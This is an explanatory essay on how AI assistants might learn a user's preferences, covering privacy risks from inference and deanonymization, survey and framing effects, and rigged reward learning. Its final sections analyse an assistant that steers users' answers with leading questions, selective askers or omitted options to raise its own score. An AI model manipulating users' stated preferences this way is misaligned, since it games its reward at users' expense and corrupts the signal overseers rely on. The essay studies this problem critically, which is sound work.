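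The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. The researchers didn't have to question travellers, but they needed data on 110 million trips. Collecting such data can reduce people's privacy, since a record of Nadia's trips to work would probably also show her trips to the clinic.

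Wang and colleagues point out that an assistant can't extract a preference from a user's records if the user has never had reason to mention or act on it. If Nadia has never flown overnight, her assistant has to ask whether she minds it, or guess.

### One record, many explanations

Nadia often answers email at eleven at night. She may like to clear her inbox before bed, or she may want to stop but find the phone hard to put down. In the first case the assistant should show her the remaining messages, and in the second it should hold them until morning. As with her early flight, her behaviour alone doesn't show which is true.

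Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her biases and mistakes. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the proof assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

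Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because some of the simplest explanations of Nadia's behaviour are absurd:

- She wants nothing, and would act this way regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails.

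A realistic account of her wants and weaknesses is more complicated than any of these. It is also about as complicated as an account in which she wants the opposite and her planner pursues the reverse of what she wants. These arguments depend on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

An observer therefore needs assumptions about people's wants or mistakes that behaviour alone can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The assistant might assume, for instance, that what Nadia says at breakfast about late emails is a better guide to what she values than what she does at night. It then has a reason to ask her, although trusting her answer is itself a normative assumption.

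A nearly correct model of how people choose may not be good enough to infer what they value. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that, when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in that model can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

What people do on social media can differ widely from what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users to rate two sets of tweets. Twitter's algorithm had picked one set by predicting what each person would reply to, share or linger over. The other set was the latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. But the users in the study rated the algorithm's choices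 only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated the political tweets it picked lower, by 0.18.

Asking people also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what each user said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, thought platforms keep measuring engagement because it suits their business, not because it reflects what users value.

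### What ordinary text reveals

An assistant that reads Nadia's messages can learn things she never meant to tell it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal attributes, such as age, income and place of birth. One person had complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. The best model's first guess matched the labels the researchers had assigned by carefully reading the profiles about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers.

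In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) later tested such guesses against what people report about themselves. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had a language model infer three facts from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Most of the evidence for country and gender was in the first 5% of a person's history.

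The errors followed stereotypes. The model treated technical topics as a sign that the user was a man, so it got the gender of half of the women wrong. It also got the nationality of about half of the Pakistani users wrong, often guessing American or British, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. The people it identified correctly lost privacy, and an assistant that relied on these guesses would have tailored its answers to the wrong profile for the others. Llama 3.3 is an old model, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes and expose more people.

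Inferring values is closer to what a value learner does. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then had an AI predict their answers to a 57-item values questionnaire. The predictions matched their answers moderately well, but the AI overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. People with that much confidence in AI may not correct an assistant that has misread them.

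Removing names from text no longer reliably hides who wrote it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents summaries of 338 people's posts on the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. The agents searched the web and correctly named 67% of the people, and 90% of the names they gave were right. This cost $1 to $4 per person. These people had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than most. But the agents also appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from interviews about how they use AI at work, which Anthropic had partly redacted and released for research.

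A model may be able to identify a writer without searching the web. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, given single texts and no web access, identified who wrote 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. It also found the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. This works only for people with a lot of writing in the model's training data. If Nadia has published little, one email won't identify her. A prolific writer can't avoid being identified by deleting old posts, because existing models have already been trained on them.

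### Facts that move to another setting

Nadia may be happy for her clinic to know her diagnosis but horrified if her manager finds out. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains this with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy she introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret.

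Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, the person it is about, its type, and the terms on which it is shared. When Nadia tells a nurse about her symptoms in confidence, all five fit the norms of healthcare. Suppose her assistant then tells a colleague that she can't meet on Tuesdays because she will be at the clinic. This is true, and Nadia gave the assistant access to her calendar, but the recipient and the terms have changed, so the assistant has wronged her. It could have told the colleague only that she isn't free on Tuesdays.

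Inference makes these norms harder to apply. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for a piece of data also cover what someone can infer from it. She finds mouse clicks and raw location readings harder still, because they seem to have no meaning of their own and so fall outside the norms entirely. A value learner uses this kind of data when it studies how long Nadia hesitates before accepting an invitation.

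Assistants with memory often share details they should keep back. CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, gives models stored details about invented users, along with tasks such as applying for a loan. One such error, according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), is putting someone's medical history in a loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models shared up to 69% of the details they should have withheld. Newer models may do better, but in *PiSAs* (2026), which tests systems that several people share, state-of-the-art models still didn't reliably keep information from users who had no right to it.

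Memory saves Nadia from answering the same question twice, but it also creates this risk. In Wang and colleagues' method, the assistant subtracts a penalty for disclosure risk once, when the user answers. A fuller calculation would count the risk again each time the assistant uses the fact in a new setting.

### Behaviour under observation

People also behave differently when they think someone is watching. Using electronic sensors in a Canadian hospital, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) found that staff cleaned their hands about three times as often in hallways where they could see an auditor as when no auditor was in sight. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell abruptly after June 2013, when the public learned how widely the US government was monitoring the internet. Neither study assigned people at random to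 be watched, so other causes may explain part of the differences.

Being watched can lead people to wash their hands more, which is good, but it can also lead them to avoid reading about a subject, which is a loss to them. In both cases, the observer also gets a misleading record. Suppose Nadia's assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that she wants to leave her job. It also thinks that if she does, there is a 90% chance she will look at job advertisements on her work computer within three months. If three months pass and it sees no sign of this, Bayes' rule lowers its estimate to about 4%. But if Nadia knows that the assistant can see her browsing, the chance that she would look at advertisements there might be only 20%, and the right estimate would then be about 26%.

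A developer could get a more accurate record by watching a person secretly, but she would then lose the chance to object. If the developer tells her that it is watching, the assistant has to allow for what she hides, and it needs more evidence about her to learn how much that is.

### Adding noise to the answers

Sometimes a developer or employer needs only a figure for the whole group. Nadia's employer might want to know what share of its staff looked for another job this year, without learning whether she did. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, makes this possible by having people give false answers at a known rate.

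In one version, an app on each person's phone reports the true answer with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. The privacy level ε (epsilon) limits how much a reply can reveal, and lower values give more privacy. At ε = 1, p is 0.73, so a "yes" is 2.7 times as likely from someone who looked for a job as from someone who didn't. A manager who thought there was a 10% chance that Nadia had looked would raise this to only 23% after seeing her "yes".

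The employer can still recover the total. If y is the share of replies that are "yes", the true share is (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1). With 45.4% "yes" replies at ε = 1, this gives (0.454 − 0.269) / 0.462, or about 40%.

The random answers protect each person's privacy but make the estimate less precise, so the employer has to take up more people's time. When the staff are evenly split, the employer needs 1 / (2p − 1)² times as many people for the same precision, which is about 4.7 times at ε = 1. A survey of 400 people would then need about 1,870. If each question has a query cost of 0.05, the total burden rises from 20 to about 94. For something true of only 10% of people, the employer needs about 11 times as many people.

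Randomised response doesn't help an assistant that wants to know what Nadia herself prefers. Her answer about the old project folder was worth 0.9 − 2.9e, where e is the chance that it is wrong. Randomised response raises e by design, so it lowers that value.

| Privacy level ε | Chance of a true answer | Respondents needed, evenly split question | Worth of Nadia's answer about the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
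| 0.5 | 62% | 16.7 times as many | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times as many | 0.12 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 times as many | 0.55 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 times as many | 0.76 |

The protection also weakens if the employer asks every month and the app draws a new random number each time, because Nadia's true answer will gradually become the more common one.

### Asking a simulation

A developer could avoid most questions by building a simulation of each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to their experiences of arrest. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. In the latest version, the researchers gave this material to Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer as each person would.

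The table shows how often different methods matched people's answers on a large social survey. The last column shows where each method falls between guessing the most common answer and asking the same people again two weeks later.

| Method | Answers matched | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
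| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 67% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Knowing someone's age, race and politics was hardly better than knowing nothing about them, so the interviews were worth having. They may not need to be so long, since the interview simulation still matched 67.1% of answers when given only a random fifth of each transcript.

The widely quoted accuracy of 85% comes from an earlier version of this work. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is a percentage of the rate at which people repeat their own answers, not of all answers. On the same scale, the best simulation in the table would score 92% and the one based on demographics 76%.

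The simulations were worse at predicting what people do when something is at stake. In games with real money, adding interviews or surveys did not improve the predictions, and none of the simulations did better than assuming everyone would make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act under different incentives. The simulations also exaggerated the effects of experiments, by a factor of 4.9 even with the fullest information, so a developer who tested a new policy on them would probably overestimate the reaction.

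*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulation that needs no interviews or individual records and can run on a laptop. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. People don't have to answer questions or reveal personal information, but an assistant can't use the simulation to learn what a particular person wants.

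Park and colleagues paid their participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Paying someone for two hours of her time doesn't settle what others may do with a model of her. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, says that for consent to be valid, the person must, among other things, be free from coercion, know the relevant facts, and not be under the power of whoever wants her consent.

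The requirement to know the facts is hard to meet when someone agrees to be simulated. Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten, and evidence from which the model could infer the answers to about four in ten. Nadia might agree to an interview about her working habits without realising that it also reveals how she votes. If her employer later uses the simulation to predict whether she would accept a pay cut, the employer is using her words against her in a negotiation she doesn't know about. Her employer also has power over her, so even a signed form may not show that she agreed freely.

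### Could a simulation be harmed?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that a very capable AI studying human psychology might simulate people in such detail that the simulations were conscious. It might put them through painful situations to see how they reacted, then delete them once it had learned enough. Bostrom calls this "mind crime" and warns that the number of victims could be enormous because a computer can run so many copies.

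There is little reason to think that today's simulated respondents have feelings. A language model that answers a survey with someone's interview in its prompt is very far from simulating that person's brain. Accurate answers aren't evidence of feelings either. Hardly anyone would say that decision trees can suffer, yet in the study by Park and colleagues, a set of them trained on survey answers matched 72.6% of responses, almost the same as the best simulation in the table.

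The worry grows if developers want simulations that can predict how Nadia would react to losing her job or her sister, because such simulations may need to reproduce much more of how her mind works. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious, and there is no accepted test for whether a particular program is. Yudkowsky has proposed looking for a test that a program can pass only if it is certainly not a person, even if many harmless programs would fail it too.

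Without such a test, small probabilities can add up. If an assistant ran a million simulations of Nadia losing her job, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious beings going through that loss would be one. A query cost that counts only the real Nadia's time would leave those simulations out.

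## Does being asked about values change them?

The calculations so far have assumed that Nadia already has a preference when her assistant asks about it, so an honest answer reports that preference. This assumption fits a question like whether she eats meat, but it fits less well if the assistant asks how much extra she would pay to avoid an overnight flight and she has never taken one. She then has to work out an answer on the spot, and her answer may depend on how the assistant phrased the question.

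### Preferences that people form as they answer

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people form many of their preferences when they are asked about them. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) draws on two decades of research in which people gave different answers to logically equivalent questions.

The best-known example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same two options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a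 one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. At most 22% could have preferred the certain programme under both descriptions, and at most 28% the gamble.

The method of answering also affects which option people seem to prefer. In a "preference reversal", someone chooses a lottery ticket with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, then puts a higher price on the ticket she turned down. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different methods put the same options in a different order.

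A value learner can cope more easily with careless answers than with answers swayed by its own wording. If Nadia's mistakes are random, they average out as the assistant asks more questions. But if it always describes overnight flights as a lost night's sleep and never as a saving, more answers will only make it more confident in a result that its wording produced. It could ask important questions both ways, though this doubles the number of questions. Matching answers would suggest that she has a settled view, and if her answers conflicted, the assistant would have reason not to rely on either.

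### From answering to acting

Tversky and Kahneman's wording changed people's answers, but it may not have changed anything else about the people. A question matters more if it changes what people do afterwards. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect.

*The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner, Miles and colleagues, 2016) pooled 116 published tests in which researchers asked people whether they intended or expected to do something. The average effect on behaviour was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people who act from 50% to about 59%. The effect was larger for students, and for behaviour that is easy or socially approved. The review found little support for several proposed explanations, including the idea that people act to avoid contradicting their own answers.

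In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) pooled 43 randomised trials with more than 104,000 people and found a much smaller effect. The researchers in six of these trials had preregistered their plans, recording what they would measure before they had any results.

| Trials | Number | Average effect | 95% interval | Share who act, if 50% would have anyway |
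|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 52% |
| Low risk of bias | 22 | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.11 | 53% |
| Not preregistered | 37 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 | 54% |
| Preregistered | 6 | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 | 49% |

The preregistered trials cast serious doubt on the general claim. Their interval ends at 0.04, just below the start of the interval for the other trials and far below 0.24. Researchers can easily leave small studies that find no effect unpublished, and Miles and colleagues found statistical signs that this had happened. In the largest trial they included, almost 40,000 people in the UK were sent a letter about a home test for bowel cancer. Half of them also got a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they intended to do the test and how much they would regret not doing it. The questionnaire didn't raise the share of people who returned the test.

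Miles and colleagues still call the effect genuine, though small and inconsistent. It remained when they included only trials with a low risk of bias, but those ratings measure how well a trial was run and can't account for unpublished trials. A better defence is that the six preregistered trials covered only screening, health checks, organ donation, drinking and sexual behaviour, while the clearest effects were for exercise (0.21) and flossing (0.50). The flossing figure, however, comes from two trials with 157 people in total. The two reviews also cover different studies, so the drop from 0.24 to 0.06 isn't purely a correction. On this evidence, a few questions on a form rarely change behaviour much, and nobody can yet reliably predict when they will.

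Being interviewed at home may affect people more than filling in a form sent by post. *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) reports five field studies in which researchers chose at random whom to survey, then tracked later behaviour without relying on self-reports. In the three health studies, being surveyed increased people's use of water treatment products or their take-up of medical insurance. In the two studies on small loans, it had no detectable effect on borrowing.

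The economist Jed Friedman writes in the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation* that households that took the survey in one of the insurance studies, in the Philippines, were 25% more likely to buy insurance, even if the offer came several months later. No more than six of the survey's hundreds of questions were about insurance, and none asked what people intended to do, so they probably weren't trying to please the interviewer or live up to a promise. Zwane and colleagues suggest that the survey reminded people of a need they had neglected. Friedman adds that borrowing may already have been on their minds.

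If that is right, the survey changed what people paid attention to, and they may have valued protection from medical bills just as much before. This still complicates value learning, because Nadia behaves as if she doesn't care about travel insurance until someone mentions it. By choosing its questions, the assistant also influences which of her values she acts on.

An assistant might ask about the same things every week for years, and the evidence on the effects of repeated questioning is mixed. Zwane and colleagues found that frequent surveys about diarrhoea distorted estimates of the benefits of cleaner water. But *Response of sensitive behaviors to frequent measurement* (2015), a randomised trial in which some people kept a weekly journal for a year and others kept none, found little evidence that the journal changed people's behaviour.

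### Conversations about a decision

A chatbot that talks through a decision with someone has far more opportunity to influence them than a questionnaire does. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether such a conversation changes the values people report, even when the chatbot tries not to take sides.

In each of three rounds, their 200 American participants read a real request for advice, wrote a reply, and rated how well 19 short descriptions of a person's values fitted them. In one request, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying with a partner in a city they both liked. The researchers turned the ratings into a score comparing personal values, such as success and independence, with social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

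The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think, without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI in the third round.

After the conversations, scores moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more than in the group that read the summary, on a scale built from ratings of 1 to 6. The shift came mainly from higher ratings for success and status, while people rated concern for others about as highly as before. By the third round, the differences from the summary group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. Roughly a third of that narrowing happened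 because the summary group kept moving towards personal values, so the chatbot users hadn't fully returned to their original scores.

These were conversations, so the result doesn't show that just being asked about values would have the same effect. The conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the summary, and no group spent the extra time thinking alone or talking to another person. Perhaps anyone who thinks longer about someone's job offer gives more weight to success. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the three chatbots all lean towards Western, individualist values, which would explain why they moved people in the same direction, but the experiment didn't test this.

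Even a brief shift in someone's values can leave a lasting error in an assistant's memory. The average participant in each chatbot group leaned slightly towards social values before the conversations and slightly towards personal ones right afterwards. If Nadia's assistant talks through a job offer with her and then records her values, it may store the shifted values and still be using them months later. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before the conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay. That would protect the record, but it wouldn't help Nadia if she had accepted the job while the shift lasted.

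### Leading questions from AI interviewers

An interviewer can influence people more directly by hinting at the answer. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) looked for such hints in interviews that two AI systems, SparkMe and MimiTalk, held with 70 workers about their use of AI. An automated audit rated each question's neutrality on a three-point scale, based on whether it introduced new content, assumed something the worker hadn't said, or implied a judgement. Both systems averaged about 2.96 or more, where higher is more neutral, and only five questions got the lowest score. In one of these, the interviewer told a data scientist that it was "great to hear" about good experiences with AI, then asked how AI had affected the value of existing skills.

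Human experts who read 20 of the transcripts were less reassuring. They rated SparkMe higher than MimiTalk for following up on what people said (4.00 out of 5 against 2.95), but some noted that its questions could be wordy or heavily framed, in ways that might restrict people's answers. SparkMe scored lower for letting participants describe things in their own terms (3.75 against 4.20), though that difference could be due to chance. An interviewer that probes further may also introduce more of its own ideas.

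Asking people whether an interviewer was fair isn't enough to tell whether the interview changed their values. Participants in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) gave their AI interviewer an average impartiality rating above the midpoint of the scale. But in the study by Rahman and colleagues, people's ratings of a chatbot didn't predict how much their values had changed.

Deliberately misleading questions can do much more harm. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), researchers asked people misleading questions in simulated witness interviews. People gave answers based on false memories 36.4% of the time when a generative chatbot asked the questions, compared with 21.6% when a survey did. The chatbot may have had a larger effect because it confirmed their wrong answers. This study was about memory, and a false memory is easier to identify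 than a false value because researchers can compare it with what happened.

### Clarifying a value or altering it

The opposite worry is that an assistant that never influences people will record the answers they have thought about least. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) argues that people facing something unfamiliar need help turning vague values into definite preferences, and that an AI system should provide it.

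In one study, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent was behaving respectfully as it picked apples around other agents' orchards. A language model showed each person a few examples and asked for their reasons. It then guessed which features mattered to them and suggested others they might consider. A second model used the whole conversation to predict that person's judgements of new examples. It scored 68% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In another study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when every option might hurt someone, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%.

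People gave the test judgements after the dialogue, and several of them said in interviews that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people moving towards the ideas in the conversation, which the second model was given as input. To find out, Blair and colleagues would have needed judgements from before the dialogue, or from people who never had one.

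Reflection also takes time. In the driving study, the dialogue took about 18 minutes on average, while labelling 50 scenarios without discussion took about 12. A simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels predicted the rest with 79% accuracy, which was better than the dialogue. For respect, where people disagreed more about what the word meant, the same approach reached only 59%, so the dialogue was a better use of their time.

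Suppose Nadia tells her assistant that she wants a more senior job, and twenty minutes later she says she would rather have her evenings free. She may have worked out what she wanted all along, or the assistant may have talked her into it. We can't tell which from her sincerity. If the new view disappears by the next day, the conversation probably produced it, but a view that lasts could still be the result of persuasion. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot designed to shift people's moral judgements changed those judgements for two weeks.

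Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people like Nadia to a dialogue that raises seniority first or one that raises free time first. If about 60% choose free evenings after either version, the order made little difference overall. If 75% choose them after one version and 35% after the other, the order determined the answer for at least 40% of people, by the same reasoning as in the disease experiment. This test would be worth running even for systems with nothing to gain from a particular answer. But it would miss any bias that both versions share, such as a leaning towards success, so researchers also need to compare the dialogue with ways of reflecting that don't involve AI.

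*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared how political views change after talking to a chatbot and after taking part in a deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions before and after reading balanced briefings, discussing them in small groups and questioning experts. The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots, most of them about policies from earlier polls and the rest about travel. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls among people who discussed policy, but there was no such pattern among those who discussed travel.

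This is some evidence that the chatbots helped people to think, since poll participants hear reasons from several sides. But unlike the polls, the chatbots didn't bring people's opinions closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than a stranger with opposing views would. They also warn that opinions can move in the same direction for different reasons, and that a poll's organisers still have to choose what goes into the briefings.

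Instead of holding a deliberative poll, Nadia's assistant could wait a week, show her both answers about her evenings and the suggestions it made in between, and ask which answer she stands by. It could also watch the choices she makes without its help and check which answer predicts them better.

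## When does a learner gain by steering the answers?

An assistant can sway Nadia's answers by accident, but it has a reason to sway them if one answer would make its job easier. Suppose its developers score it by how well its bookings match what she has told it she wants. It can easily find cheap flights, but few flights get her home by evening. The assistant will score higher if she says she cares mostly about price, so it gains by asking in a way that produces that answer. The problem arises when a system pursues a reward function it is still learning, because its actions can change the goal it is scored on.

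### Choosing a goal by choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the incentive with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Whatever the parent says becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother gives the higher reward, but the child learns nothing from her answer.

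The child will even accept a loss to get the goal with the higher reward. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1. Both a future banker and a future doctor would then do better to ask the father, since the banker would get 10 instead of 9 and the doctor 1 instead of 0. The child still asks the mother, because a reward of 9 as a banker is better than 1 as a doctor.

A learning process is riggable if the learner's own actions can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is unriggable if no action can shift that average. It is uninfluenceable if the answer depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot alter. The same child can be in any of these positions, depending on what it believes about its parents:

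| What the child believes | Learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but it doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable, but influenceable | Decides the career if they disagree, without changing the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

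In symbols, let h be everything the learner does and sees, and P(R | h) the probability that it then gives to reward function R. Its average reward function is e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R, summed over every R. The process is unriggable if, at every earlier stage g,

Σ P(h | g, π) e(h), summed over every h,

is the same for every policy π (every rule the learner might use to choose its actions). The process is uninfluenceable if

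P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over every μ,

where μ (mu) is a way the world might be. The learner's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but they can't affect P(R | μ), which links each possible world to a goal.

In the second row of the table, asking either parent gives an average of half banker and half doctor, so the process is unriggable. It isn't uninfluenceable, though. In the world μ where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, asking her would make the child certain of banking and asking him would make the child certain of medicine, so P(banker | μ) would have to be both 1 and 0.

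### A fair average can hide a reversal

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but a learner can still manipulate some unriggable ones. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess, where a coin toss determines whether it plays white or black and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it gets its reward for a black win when it plays white, and for a white win when it plays black. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

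An audit of averages would miss an assistant's mistakes about individual users when those mistakes cancel out. If half of the users want short replies and half want thorough ones, an assistant that swapped the two groups would be wrong about every user but still report the right proportions.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same average reward function as some uninfluenceable process, given a large enough set of possible worlds. But that uninfluenceable process can involve strange goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, so the proof doesn't show that unriggable processes are safe.

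### Asking what the answer would have been

One remedy, which works for any learning process, is to define the agent's goal by what people would have said without its influence. Suppose we tell an agent to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the goal itself. If we instead tell it to pursue the goal that person would have written if we had never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging a message, because a forgery isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

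To apply this, developers choose a default policy π, and the agent pursues the goal it would have learned by following π:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h), summed over every h.

The agent is free to act differently from π, but its actions no longer affect the goal. In a test of this "counterfactual" learner on a small grid, the agent asked a parent by walking to them, then collected either money (a reward of 10 for a banker) or a stethoscope (a reward of 1 for a doctor). Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

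| Parents' answers | Standard learner, by its own score | Standard learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, both learners already know what the mother will say, but the standard learner has to walk over and ask her before banking becomes its goal. In the second row, the standard learner asks neither parent. Until it asks, its goal is half banker and half doctor, so it takes the money and counts it as worth 5. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer. The counterfactual learner's advantage there depends on the researchers' decision that the mother is right, which the method can't justify.

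The method also requires someone to define "asking" and "parent" in advance, and precisely enough for a machine, because a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The learner also has to predict an answer that nobody gave. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that it can do this only if people's reactions follow stable patterns that it can discover, and that it may ignore a genuine change of mind. If Nadia tries a night train that her assistant suggested and loves it, a counterfactual learner may keep relying on what she would have said without the suggestion.

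The assistance game removes the incentive in a different way, since misleading the person doesn't raise the machine's score. But the designer has to specify how people's answers relate to their preferences, and the machine can't check this because it never observes the preferences. If the designer assumes that Nadia's answers are equally reliable however the assistant words its questions, the assistant won't discount her answers to leading questions.

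### Steering with an ordinary question

Nadia's assistant has several ways to do what the child does:

- It can choose whom to ask. The finance director will say that price matters most, and Nadia may not.
- It can choose when to ask. She may care more about price while filing her expenses than on the morning after a late flight.
- It can choose the words, such as "keep your travel costs down" or "get you home for dinner".
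- It can choose the options, and leave out the one that is hardest to deliver.

Suppose half of the people in Nadia's position care mostly about price and half about evenings. A suitable booking is worth 10 to the first group but only 4 to the second, because even the best evening flights are inconvenient. The wrong kind of booking is worth 0 to either group. Everyone answers a neutral question truthfully, but if asked a leading question about keeping costs down, 90% of people answer "price", whatever they care about.

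| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer "price" | 50% | 90% |
| Assistant's average score, taking answers at face value | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Average worth of the bookings to the users | 7.0 | 4.7 |

The assistant's score in the last column is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4. It gains 2.4 from the leading question, while the users lose 2.3. The users would have done better if the assistant had asked nothing and booked everyone cheap flights, which is worth 5 on average. A learner that tried to serve the users' actual preferences would choose the neutral question.

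If the assistant's training rewards high scores, it will come to favour whichever wording produces them, whether or not it understands why that wording works. Arbital warns of the same incentive when it says that a system may learn to word its requests so that people say yes.

### What happened when developers trained on approval

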